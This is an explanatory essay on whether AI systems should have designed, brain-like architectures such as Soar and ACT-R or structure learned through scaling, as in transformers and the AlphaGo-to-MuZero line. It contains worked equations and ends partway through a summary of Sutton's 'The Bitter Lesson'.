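# Whether brain-like structure in AI should be designed or learned, and what the scaling of language models shows

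## What the dispute is about

Researchers in artificial intelligence disagree about whether the internal organisation of a generally intelligent machine should be designed or learned. Developers could design separate modules for memory, planning and language, decide what information passes between them, and program or train each one. Or they could train one large neural network on a lot of data and see what structure forms inside it. The modular approach has a long history in cognitive science, where Soar and ACT-R are the best-known examples. The single-network approach owes much of its following to language models, especially BERT, which Google published in 2018, and GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020.

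The whole brain architecture approach, which a Tokyo-based initiative has promoted since 2015, is one of the most literal attempts to design AI with brain-like structure. *The whole brain architecture approach* (Yamakawa, 2021) proposes one software module for each major organ of the brain (neocortex, basal ganglia, hippocampus, amygdala and so on), with machine learning inside the modules and connections between them that follow the brain's own. The rationale is that engineers can combine computing mechanisms in too many ways to try them all, and staying close to the brain, a working example of general intelligence, narrows the search. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) describes the opposite practice, in which researchers train a fairly generic network on the task and add other ingredients only when it fails without them.

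### Networks, training and the next word

A neural network consists of many simple units, called neurons because brain cells loosely inspired them. The units are arranged in layers, and each one takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each number by the strength of the connection it arrived on, adds up the results and passes on a new number. The connection strengths, together with a threshold for each neuron, are the network's parameters. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) counts N thresholds and N² connection strengths for a network of N neurons in which every neuron connects to every other, so a thousand neurons already have just over a million parameters.

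Training sets these values automatically. It starts from random ones, runs an example through the network, measures the error in the output (the loss), and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this with more examples, millions or billions of times. This process produces internal features that no programmer wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that in a network for images, early layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, which later layers combine into faces or objects.

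A language model is a network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text begins "So long and thanks for", and the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your", 0.08 to "that" and almost nothing to any other word. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Here it is about 0.82 (−ln 0.44) if the next word is "all" and about 2.53 if it is "that". Training adjusts the parameters to make the actual next word more probable in the same context. Pretraining does this over a very large body of unlabelled text, before any training for a particular task. No human has to mark the answers, because the text itself supplies them.

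Predicting text well takes more than grammar. In two examples from Jurafsky and Martin, a model needs to connect three names with flowers to complete "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by", and it needs a little arithmetic to complete "The square root of 4 is". A network that gets both right has learned some botany and some arithmetic through the same training to predict text, and no programmer gave it a place to store either. Much of the dispute is about whether it has formed such places anyway.

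BERT, GPT-3 and most later language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text. At every layer, a mechanism called attention computes how relevant the other positions are to each one and draws more information from the more relevant ones. At the word "for" in the example, the network can draw directly on "thanks" and on "So long". GPT-style models use only earlier words, while BERT uses the words on both sides of a gap. A transformer repeats the same few operations across many layers, and no part of its layout corresponds to a faculty of language or of planning.

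### What is fixed and what varies

A cognitive architecture is a fixed design of memories, processes and their connections, meant to support all of a mind's abilities. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Thoughts on Architecture*, treats such a design as a hypothesis about which fixed structures and processes together yield a mind, and summarizes the idea in the equation system = architecture + variations. The mechanisms stay fixed while knowledge and skills change, much as a building stays the same while its furniture changes.

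Machine-learning researchers also speak of a network's architecture, which causes some confusion. Like a cognitive architecture, a transformer has a fixed part (its layers and attention mechanism) and a variable part (its parameters), so both camps fix something in advance. But designers specify the fixed part of a cognitive architecture in terms of mental functions, such as storing facts or choosing goals, and they don't specify a transformer's that way. Built-in structure is organisation that a designer puts into a system before it learns. Learned structure is organisation that forms inside a network during training without anyone specifying it.

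Some built-in structure is unavoidable, as a puzzle from Zador shows. Asked for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. A procedure that fits polynomials of degree four has five free parameters for four data points, so it can fit all four numbers exactly and then continue with any number, including 42. A procedure restricted to straight lines gives 10. Both answers fit the data, so the choice between them has to come from the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever in its design makes it favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict agreement with the training examples (quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, 2025).

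Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, compare the strength of the biases, or built-in assumptions, in common parts of neural networks. A fully connected layer, where any input can affect any output, assumes very little. A convolutional layer, long the standard part for images, applies one small filter to every patch of an image. This assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same wherever it appears. Those assumptions are mostly right for photographs, so the network needs less data. An assumption that is wrong for the task hinders learning. Battaglia and colleagues conclude that the choice between hand-engineering and learning everything from data is a false one.

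Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, offers a way to say how much a designer has built in:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate formats of representation, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would set r and k to zero, keep a tiny, and leave the rest to e. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who wants more built in, debated the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun in October 2017 and proposed ten candidates for innate machinery. By Marcus's account, LeCun thought that none of the ten needed to be innate. Even LeCun's position cannot be a true blank slate, because a theorem known as "no free lunch" implies that no learning algorithm is best for every problem, so whoever chooses an algorithm has already chosen a bias. The dispute is therefore over how much to build in, and of what kind. In a transformer,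 k is about zero because the parameters start out random, and e is enormous, but people chose its a and r, which include attention, the division of text into word-like pieces and the training rule.

### What it means to resemble a brain

"Brain-like" can refer to several levels, and a system may match the brain at one of them and at no other.

The most physical level is parts and wiring. Yamakawa's modules are meant to copy the brain at this level, which requires choosing how much detail to include. Yamakawa argues that describing only large regions gives too little guidance to reproduce what a brain does, while including the chemistry inside each neuron would make the design unmanageable and require too much computation. The smallest unit in the proposal is therefore a population of neurons of one type in one region.

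An AI system can also resemble the brain in how it divides work among its parts. People who lose the fusiform face area, a patch of cortex, permanently lose some of their ability to process faces. Human brains also use largely distinct networks for language, formal reasoning, thinking about other minds and thinking about physical objects. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ask in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* whether this arrangement is a principle of intelligence or an accident of biology, and look for it in trained neural networks.

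An AI system can also resemble the brain in its representations, the patterns of activity that stand for things. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* notes that by 2016 researchers had used the internal features of image-recognition networks to predict patterns of neural response in the visual cortex of humans and macaques. This shows a similarity in how the networks and the brain encode a picture, but not whether they are wired alike.

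Behaviour is the last kind of evidence, and the weakest about a system's internal mechanisms. Van der Velde (2022), in *Towards a neural architecture of language*, points out that a traveller can cover 1000 miles by bicycle in days or by racecar in hours. The arrival doesn't show which vehicle was used, but the conditions of the journey reveal more. GPT models train on more sentences than a person meets in a lifetime, which van der Velde takes as a sign that their mechanisms differ from the brain's.

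In this dispute, brain-like organisation refers to the two middle levels. A system has it if its division of labour, or its way of representing things, matches one measured in brains. Neither copying the brain's anatomy nor producing correct answers guarantees such a match.

One objection is that brain-like structure doesn't matter if a system's answers are correct, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Zador replies that a plane is faster than a bird and carries more cargo but cannot dive into water for a fish, and that what people want from a general AI is so closely fitted to human capacities that only a machine structured like a brain could supply it. This conjecture is contested. It also supports designing the structure less than it seems to, since a network that acquired the right structure during training would satisfy it just as well.

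### Designers, learning and outer search

Structure can enter a system by three routes. In the first, a designer puts it there, which Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, calls the "manual AI approach". Researchers first find each piece that intelligence requires, then work out how to assemble the pieces. Clune lists dozens of candidate pieces and expects the assembly to be extremely difficult too, partly because a module that works well with some parts may work badly with others. The successful attempts Clune cites combined roughly six to thirteen pieces.

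Structure can form through learning, as the features in an image network do, or a slower process outside the learner can select it. Evolution is the obvious example of such a process. Zador describes it as an outer loop that runs over generations, around an inner loop of learning that runs within a lifetime. Evolution cannot specify every connection in a human brain, because the genome is too small. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections, and naming the target of each connection takes about 37 bits, so a full wiring list would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters of two bits each, so the list is roughly 600,000 times too large to fit. The genome can therefore hold only rules for wiring, and experience determines the rest. Zador thinks this limit may be useful, because short rules tend to be general. Young rats form a map of space the first time they explore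 outside the nest, so the capacity for maps is innate, but each map's contents depend on where the rat has been.

Clune wants to automate the outer loop, with algorithms that search for network designs, learning rules and suitable training environments. Evolution is proof that such a search can produce general intelligence, but the search may need a great deal of computation, since natural evolution used an amount that Clune calls unfathomable. In 2021, Yamakawa accepted that a machine could search the space of designs but thought the computing power was out of reach for the time being.

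Small versions of the search now need little computing power. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) builds on a prototype by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which a language model edits the code that trains another network, runs it for five minutes, and keeps or reverts the change depending on the prediction error. Older automated searches chose from options that people had written, so human designers still shaped the results. In *EvoTreeNAD* (2026), language models construct complete networks without such options or a starting design, and then evolve them. But the language models that propose the designs learned from text that contains many human designs.

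The routes are easier to separate in animals than in AI. Pretraining looks like learning, but Zador suggests that it also repeats the work of evolution, and that "supervised evolution" would be about as good a name for much of it. If so, it is unfair to compare a model's reading with a child's, because the child starts with the results of half a billion years of vertebrate evolution. Van der Velde rejects this defence because pretraining on English prepares a model for English, whereas a child's inherited equipment works for any language. The objection has less force against current systems, which converse fluently in many languages, though they had to be trained on those languages first.

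### Three separate claims about scale

In this debate, scale means more parameters, training data and computing power. People who cite BERT and GPT-3 in support of learned structure may be making any of three claims.

One claim is that scale yields ability, meaning that larger networks trained on more data do more things and do them better. Test scores bear directly on this claim, but the meaning of "scale" has become less clear. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, past gains came largely from bigger models and more data and computing power in initial training, while gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from further training after pretraining and from extra computation while the system is in use. Whether these newer methods count as scaling is partly a matter of definition, so people who agree on the scores can still disagree about what produced them.

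Another claim is that scale yields brain-like organisation. Testing it requires examining the models' internals, because scores don't reveal how a model is organised. Han and colleagues found that six large models use mostly different neurons for language and for each of three kinds of reasoning, while the much smaller GPT-2 shows only the split between language and everything else. However, GPT-2 also could not do the reasoning tasks, so the comparison does not separate the effect of size from that of ability.

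The remaining claim is that scale is a practical path to general intelligence (AGI), and much depends on the word "practical". Developing a leading system from scratch already costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) granted that the language models of mid-2023 had tremendous strengths, but denied that improving them step by step was a viable route to human-level AGI "in practical terms given realizable amounts of compute resources". AGI roughly means the ability to handle the full range of tasks people can, including unfamiliar ones, but Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term, concedes that it has no agreed definition. Clune accepts "as smart or smarter than humans", while Goertzel requires at least human ability in every major respect, a much harder standard to meet.

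Scaling could make a language model more capable, give it a brain-like structure, or provide an affordable route to general intelligence, without doing the other two. If a laboratory made a model a hundred times larger, the new model might pass law examinations that the old one failed, but have nothing inside it that resembles a brain, and the next increase in size might require more text and electricity than anyone can get. Alternatively, the model's neurons might form separate groups for language and reasoning, as brain scans would suggest, while its examination results stay the same. Or the larger model might do no better than the old one by itself and look nothing like a brain, but respond to cheap further training that had no effect on the smaller model, and so reach general intelligence at a price somebody is willing to pay.

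## Cognitive architectures designed by hand, from 1983

Cognitive architectures began as a proposal for reforming psychology. In the early 1970s Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, complained to a meeting of psychologists that their experiments were excellent but would not combine into a general theory. Each experiment settled a small question, such as whether people have one kind of memory store or two, and came with its own theory. People can also do the same task by several methods, so researchers could always explain a new result by supposing a new method. Newell wanted a theory with fixed memories, fixed basic operations and a fixed way of choosing the next operation, because this would limit the methods a person could be using. One of his suggestions was to write a single program that could take a whole intelligence test.

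Newell made the full case in his 1990 book, *Unified Theories of Cognition*. "It is one mind that minds them all", he wrote. He argued that almost any piece of behaviour depends on many parts of the mind, so a theory of just one part is likely to go wrong. Some psychologists doubted that a single program could serve as a unified theory. *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995) objected that Newell had not dealt with the difficulties that psychology's grand theories faced in the 1930s, or with the problem of irrelevant specification. This problem arises because a programmer has to settle thousands of details before a program will run, and it is hard to tell which of them are claims about the mind.

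### Soar

Newell's own candidate was Soar, which began in 1983 with John Laird's doctoral work. Newell, Laird and Paul Rosenbloom developed it together. A Soar agent stores its knowledge of how to act in if-then rules, and keeps the current situation and its goals in a working memory that the rules can read. The rules propose, compare and carry out operators, which are single physical or mental steps such as moving a block or recalling a fact. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes a cycle that selects and applies one operator at a time.

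Suppose a Soar agent controls a robot arm and has three blocks, A, B and C, side by side on a table. Its goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The cycle starts with input, when the vision system puts the blocks' positions into working memory. Every rule that matches the situation then fires. One rule proposes moving any clear block onto any other clear block, and it fires six times because each block could go onto either of the other two. Any rules the agent has for evaluating operators also fire, and they can mark an operator as better than another, as the best available or as unacceptable. A fixed procedure then uses these preferences to pick one operator.

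A new agent has no rules for evaluating moves in this task, so it cannot choose among the six candidates. Soar treats this as an impasse and creates a substate, a temporary workspace whose subgoal is to make the choice. The same cycle runs inside the substate, where the agent can simulate each move and its result. Putting B on C leaves one move to finish the tower, while any other first move leaves at least two. The substate returns a preference for putting B on C, which resolves the impasse, and Soar deletes the rest of the substate. Another rule sends the command to the arm, and the cycle begins again.

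Soar also learns from the episode, through a process its developers call chunking. It traces back through the rules that produced the preference and collects the facts about the original situation that they relied on. These facts become the conditions of a new rule, with the preference as its action. Here the new rule might roughly be to prefer moving one block onto another if the goal is to have it there, the lower block is already in place and both are clear. The next time the agent faces a similar choice, the rule fires immediately and no impasse arises.

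Impasses also occur when no rule proposes an operator, or when the agent has chosen an operator but doesn't know how to carry it out. An agent that selects "move block" but has no rule for moving a block can work out in a substate that it should pick the block up and put it down, and then break those steps into gripper movements. Soar plans and divides large tasks through this one general mechanism, without a separate planning module.

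Chunking mostly makes an agent faster. It stores conclusions the agent has already reached by slower reasoning, so it can't supply knowledge the agent couldn't work out, look up or observe. It also requires the decisions in the substate to be deterministic. Later versions of Soar added long-term memories for facts and past episodes, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the agent's preferences according to reward.

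### ACT-R

ACT-R, which John Anderson and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University, is meant mainly to predict what people do, how long they take and what mistakes they make. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes separate modules for vision, hand movements, memory for facts and the current goal. The modules work in parallel, and each puts its result in a buffer, a small store that holds one item. A central set of rules can read only the buffers. At each step, which takes about 50 milliseconds, one rule fires and changes them. A person who sees the numbers 64 and 36 might add them, subtract them or dial them on a telephone, and the content of the goal buffer determines which rule applies.

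This design leads to testable predictions about timing. In an experiment that Anderson and colleagues discuss, volunteers took 279 milliseconds to respond by hand to a position on a screen and 445 milliseconds to respond aloud to a tone. When they did both at once, the times were 283 and 456 milliseconds, so there was almost no interference. ACT-R can explain this result even though it allows only one rule to fire at a time. People take longer to detect the tone than the position, so in the model the two tasks rarely need a rule at the same moment.

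The most successful part of ACT-R is its account of memory. Every stored fact has a base-level activation, B, that depends on how long ago the person used it:

B = ln(t₁⁻ᵈ + t₂⁻ᵈ + … + tₙ⁻ᵈ)

Each t is the time since one use of the fact, and d is the rate of decay, which modellers normally set to 0.5. If someone used a fact 4, 25 and 100 seconds ago, the three uses contribute 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The sum is 0.8, so B is ln 0.8, or about −0.22. With d at 0.5, the contribution of a use halves each time its age quadruples, so forgetting is fast at first and then slow.

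The fact's total activation, A, is B plus a boost from whatever the person is currently attending to. The probability of recall is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A − τ)/s))

where τ is a threshold and s is the amount of random noise, usually about 0.4. The threshold varies between models. If it is −0.5 and there is no boost from context, the person in the example has a 67% chance of recalling the fact. One more use a second ago would raise the chance to 94%, while five minutes without any use would reduce it to about 4%. Recall time is proportional to e^(−A), so the extra use would also make recall more than twice as fast.

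Anderson and colleagues applied the theory to an experiment in which people practised recognising sentences such as "A hippie was in the park" for ten days. Some people and places appeared in one sentence and others in three. ACT-R predicts slower recognition for those in three, because the more facts "hippie" is linked to, the weaker each link is. The predicted and measured times had a correlation of 0.986 after the researchers fitted only two numbers, which set the scale of the times but not their pattern. The decay formula has independent support, because Anderson and Schooler found in 1991 that it matches how the odds of needing an item again depend on its past occurrences. ACT-R's designers thus took this part of the mind's structure from the statistics of the environment.

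The precision of the equations can make the whole theory seem better specified than it is. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013), a tutorial from outside the ACT-R group, says that the theory's definition is spread over many articles and books, none complete, and that important parts change from one to the next without explanation.

### The Common Model and its test on brain scans

In 2017 Laird, Christian Lebiere (of ACT-R) and Rosenbloom proposed the Common Model of Cognition, a summary of what Soar, ACT-R and Rosenbloom's later architecture Sigma share. It has five modules: perception, motor control, working memory, a declarative memory for facts and experiences, and a procedural memory for skills. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, explains that the modules exchange information almost entirely through working memory, and that learning changes their contents but never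 the connections between them. Complex thought comes from long sequences of short cycles, with no extra modules for language or planning.

The agreement between the architectures is weaker evidence because their designers did not work independently. Soar's activation formula, for example, comes from ACT-R. The architectures also still differ in important ways. Soar puts no limit on working memory, which helps in building capable agents, while ACT-R restricts it to the buffers, which helps in modelling people. A Soar agent can use a new rule after learning it once, but to match human learning closely, Laird's group had to change Soar so that it needed repetition.

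Stocco, Sibert and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the human connectome data*, tested whether the Common Model also describes the brain. They used scans of 200 people doing seven tasks and matched each part of the model to a region: declarative memory to the hippocampus and the tissue around it, working memory to the prefrontal cortex, procedural memory to the basal ganglia, and perception and action to the sensory and motor cortices. They then wrote equations in which activity in each region depends on activity in the regions that the model connects to it, and fitted the equations to the scans. They did the same with six other wiring plans for comparison. In three, information passes up and down a hierarchy, and in the other three it all goes through a central hub. The Common Model explained the data best in every task and over all tasks together. Sibert, Hake and Stocco (2022), in *The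 Structured Mind at Rest*, compared it with six alternatives on scans of people who were doing no task, and it again explained the data best.

These results support the model's wiring only against the rivals that the researchers chose. Five regions allow 20 one-way connections, which can be combined into about a million wiring plans. *Inferring a Cognitive Architecture from Multi-Task Neuroimaging Data* points out that Stocco and colleagues may have left out a better one. The method also predicts activity poorly in some regions and some people, which makes the ranking less certain. The three researchers who proposed the model were also among the seven who published the 2021 test. Even a perfect result would show only how large regions divide the work, not that they contain anything like Soar's rules or that a machine with this layout would be intelligent.

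### OpenCog

Goertzel, who doubts that scaling language models is a practical route to AGI, has pursued a different design since 2008 in the open-source project OpenCog. OpenCog stores everything in one large graph, where nodes represent things and concepts, and links represent relations between them. Numbers attached to the nodes and links record how likely they are to be true and how much attention the system should give them. Several learning and reasoning processes work on the graph at once. One draws logical conclusions from uncertain facts, another evolves small programs that capture patterns in data, and another moves attention around the graph.

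Each process tends to get stuck because the number of possibilities grows too quickly. The logic process, for example, might have millions of inferences to draw about an unfamiliar animal. If the evolutionary process has already found that animals with certain markings tend to be poisonous, it can add this pattern to the graph, and the logic process can start from there. Goertzel calls this mutual help cognitive synergy. Soar responds to every impasse with the same cycle, whereas OpenCog relies on a different algorithm to help. Its designers therefore have to make sure that each process can use what the others produce. Clune expects this assembly problem to make the manual approach very hard. OpenCog has not yet produced a broadly capable system.

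### Whether thought needs symbols

Soar, ACT-R and OpenCog all store knowledge mainly in symbol structures, in which the parts of a thought are separate items that the system can take out and recombine. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, makes the best-known argument that minds must work this way. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that all human thought has a property they call systematicity. For example, anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. A symbol system has this property automatically, because both thoughts consist of the same three symbols, and a system that can combine them in one order can combine them in the other. But a neural network could be built to represent the first thought and not the second, so the theory that minds are neural networks doesn't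 explain why minds are systematic. If a designer arranges a network's units so that it is always systematic, Fodor and Pylyshyn say, the designer has only built a symbol system out of neurons.

Paul Smolensky and other defenders of neural networks replied that a network can mathematically combine patterns of activity for "John" and for "the one who loves", which gives a thought parts without giving it discrete symbols. In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether ordinary recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, learn to be systematic. They used SCAN, a set of about 20,000 simple commands that a network has to translate into actions, such as "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP. When the test commands were a random sample, the best networks got over 99% right. But when the networks had seen "jump" only by itself in training, along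 with "walk twice", "run twice" and many other combinations, they got about 1% of the new commands with "jump" right, though a person who knows what "twice" means would find these easy.

*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, *Nature*, 2023) reported a very different result. Lake and Baroni trained a small, standard transformer on 100,000 miniature tasks. Each task gave invented words new meanings, which the network had to work out from a few examples before it could interpret a new instruction. Memorising the meanings didn't help because they changed in the next task, so the network had to learn how to combine words. On a similar task, 25 people answered correctly about 81% of the time and the network about 82%, and the network made some of the same kinds of mistakes. The same training method reduced errors on the "jump" test to below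 1%, but it still failed completely on SCAN commands that required longer action sequences than any in training.

The 2023 result is strong evidence against the view that a network needs built-in symbols to behave systematically. It is weaker evidence that systematicity appears without any design, since Lake and Baroni chose the training tasks to produce it. Fodor and Pylyshyn's defenders can also say that the network has merely learned to implement a symbol system. Even then, nobody had to build that system by hand, which is the point most relevant to engineers. The volunteers' errors also suggest that human thought is less reliably systematic than the 1988 argument assumes.

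In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025), Florian Redhardt, Yassir Akram and Simon Schug found that plain networks learn to handle new combinations of familiar parts when given more data and more units, provided that the training examples cover enough of the possible combinations. In the networks that succeeded, a linear readout could recover the separate parts of a task from the internal activity. The ability and an internal organisation that supports it therefore appeared together, which links two of the claims about scale in a small, controlled setting. The researchers did not test whether this organisation resembles a brain's.

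### What the architectures achieved and lacked

Hand-designed architectures could do things that neural networks of the same period could not. TacAir-Soar, a 1990s system with more than 8,000 rules, flew every kind of US fixed-wing tactical air mission in military simulations. It could change its mission in flight and communicated in standard military language. Developers have also used Soar to control more than 20 kinds of robot. One Soar agent, Rosie, has learned over 60 games and puzzles from spoken or written instructions, often from a single lesson. ACT-R became a standard tool for modelling how people remember, drive and use computers, and tutoring software based on it has taught mathematics in thousands of American schools.

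None of these systems became broadly capable, as Laird acknowledges in the introduction to Soar. Of 15 abilities that a human-like agent should have, Laird rates Soar "yes" on eight, including real-time action and planning, "partial" on five, including language and learning, and "no" on a sense of self and common sense. Laird adds that a harsher judge would change many of the yeses to "partial", because showing an ability in a few tasks doesn't show that it is general enough for all of them. After 40 years of work on Soar, Laird still thinks that essential elements are missing, above all an agent's ability to build up its own competence from a modest start. Rosie, for example, cannot learn new abstract concepts without close human guidance.

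Much of the trouble seems to be that people had to supply the knowledge. They wrote the rules for TacAir-Soar, and its knowledge of air combat was of no use for cooking or conversation. Soar has no built-in way to learn new perceptual categories, so someone has to connect its symbols to camera input. Language is especially hard to cover with rules because it touches on everything people know, and by 2003 ACT-R's developers rated it below neural networks on language. Laird leaves open whether Soar lacks common sense because nobody has given it enough knowledge or because its memories and learning mechanisms could not handle that knowledge. The record of these systems shows that a sensible arrangement of memories and processes is not enough to make a system generally intelligent, but it doesn't prove that a designed architecture could never work, since only a fairly small community built them.

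Language models now offer a way to separate the two explanations because they can supply the missing knowledge. By 2022 the Soar group at the University of Michigan was publishing work on prompting them to help agents learn tasks. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses language models to write Soar rules from descriptions in ordinary language. In *CogRec* (2025), a system that makes recommendations, Soar runs its usual cycle until it reaches an impasse. It then sends a description of the problem to a language model and uses chunking to store the answer as a permanent rule. This removes much of the work of writing rules by hand, but Soar's guarantee that a new rule follows from its own reasoning doesn't cover the language model's advice, so a mistaken answer can also become a permanent rule. Other developers start with the language model and add memories and control loops. *From Cognitive Architectures to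 Language Agents* (2026) traces several of those additions back to Soar and ACT-R.

Researchers have also pursued Newell's original aim, a unified theory of cognition, with a learned model. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) starts from a pretrained language model and trains it further on more than ten million choices that people made in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models in almost every experiment. Researchers can still use ACT-R to explain a slow answer by the activation of a particular memory, but Centaur has no such labelled parts.

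## Learned systems overtake designed ones, 2012 to 2019

In computer vision, as in cognitive architectures, people used to supply most of the knowledge by hand. A typical image-recognition system of the 2000s described each patch of an image using features that researchers had designed. SIFT, one of the best-known features, records the directions in which brightness changes within the patch. Only the last stage, which matched these descriptions to labels such as "leopard", learned from examples.

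In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, AlexNet, in the annual ImageNet competition. It had learned its own features from about 1.2 million labelled photographs. Each entry had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a picture belonged to. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong on 15.3% of the test pictures, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry, which used hand-designed features. Within a few years nearly all competitive vision systems learned their features.

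Learned features beat designed ones in 2012, but AlexNet still had a lot of structure that people had designed for images. Five of its eight layers were convolutional, which means they applied the same small filters across the whole image and so needed far fewer parameters. In a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, connecting every pixel to every unit in a layer of the same size takes 100 million connection strengths, while a 3-by-3 filter takes nine. LeCun saw no need for innate machinery in the 2017 debate, but his pioneering work on convolution in 1989 had the opposite emphasis. Marcus quotes his conclusion from that time that generalisation improves "as the amount of built-in knowledge goes up".

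### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Game-playing programs give clearer evidence, because Google's London laboratory DeepMind removed the hand-made parts of one program in stages and measured the results. The program played Go, in which a position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can check every line of play. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, first trained a network on 30 million positions from human games, until it predicted the human move 57% of the time. A copy of this network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. Another network learned from self-play games to estimate who would win from a given position.

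Their program, AlphaGo, used these networks to guide a tree search, which people had programmed. The search tries out many possible continuations, and at each position along the way it picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average result of the move so far, P is the probability the first network gave it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c sets the weight of the second term. An untried move with P = 0.4 gets a bonus of 0.4c, which falls to 0.1c after three tries. The search therefore starts with moves that have a high P and keeps returning to those with good results. AlphaGo judged a new position by averaging the other network's estimate with the result of a rollout, a very fast simulated game.

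AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016. Human knowledge still helped at this stage. The network trained to imitate human players guided the search better than the stronger network trained by self-play, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

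A year later human knowledge no longer helped. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started a new program, AlphaGo Zero, from random parameters and gave it no human games. Before each move in self-play, the search produces a set of move probabilities, π, that are usually better than the network's own, p. The game ends with a result, z, of +1 or −1, which the network had predicted as v. Training then reduces

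(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small term that discourages large parameters. The network learns to guess immediately what the search found slowly, and the improved network makes the next search stronger.

After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master used the same algorithm and network design but also used human games and hand-made features, so this match is a fairly direct test of whether those additions still helped.

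AlphaGo Zero also learned Go in a different order from people. It rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later played previously unknown variants more often. Ladders, a kind of capture, are among the first things human beginners learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them late. A comparison network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero but played worse, so the stronger system resembled people less, at least in its behaviour.

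Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and called the result AlphaZero. AlphaGo Zero had used the symmetry of the Go board to turn each training position into eight by rotating and reflecting it. They dropped this step because it doesn't work in chess, where pawns only move forward. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, report the final matches. Against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six. It won 91.2% of its games against the shogi champion Elmo and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. Stockfish relied on thousands of hand-made rules and examined about 60 million positions a second, a thousand times as many as AlphaZero.

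AlphaZero's search needed a perfect simulator of the game to work out the board after each imagined move. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues replaced the simulator with a learned one. In their program, MuZero, one network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers. A second takes this list and an imagined action and predicts a new list and a reward. A third uses the list to predict move probabilities and the expected outcome. The networks are trained only to predict the reward, move probabilities and outcome accurately, so nothing forces the numbers to correspond to a board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. The same algorithm also set a record across 57 Atari games, beating the best earlier program on 42 of them.

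| Hand-made part | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | yes | no | no | no |
| Hand-made Go features | yes | no | no | no |
| Rollouts | yes | no | no | no |
| Symmetry of the board | yes | yes | no | no |
| Game rules inside the search | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Legal moves in the actual position | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Tree search | yes | yes | yes | yes |
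| Convolution | yes | yes | yes | yes |

AlphaGo Zero still depended heavily on the designed parts it kept. It scored 5,185 with its tree search and 3,055 without it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. But the score without search was close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui using search, so the trained network had learned much of what the older program had to calculate. Two changes that people made to the network's design, a newer type of layer and the merging of two networks into one, added roughly 600 points each.

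### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew a general conclusion from this kind of history. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, is barely two pages long, and its argument comes down to four premises:

1. Computing power gets exponentially cheaper, so a researcher who waits slightly longer than a typical project lasts will have vastly more of it.
2. Knowledge that researchers build into a system helps at first, but the gains level off and the knowledge eventually gets in the way.
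3. Search and learning keep improving as computing power grows.
4. The two approaches could coexist in principle, but time spent on one is time not spent on the other, and hand-made knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that make it harder to scale.

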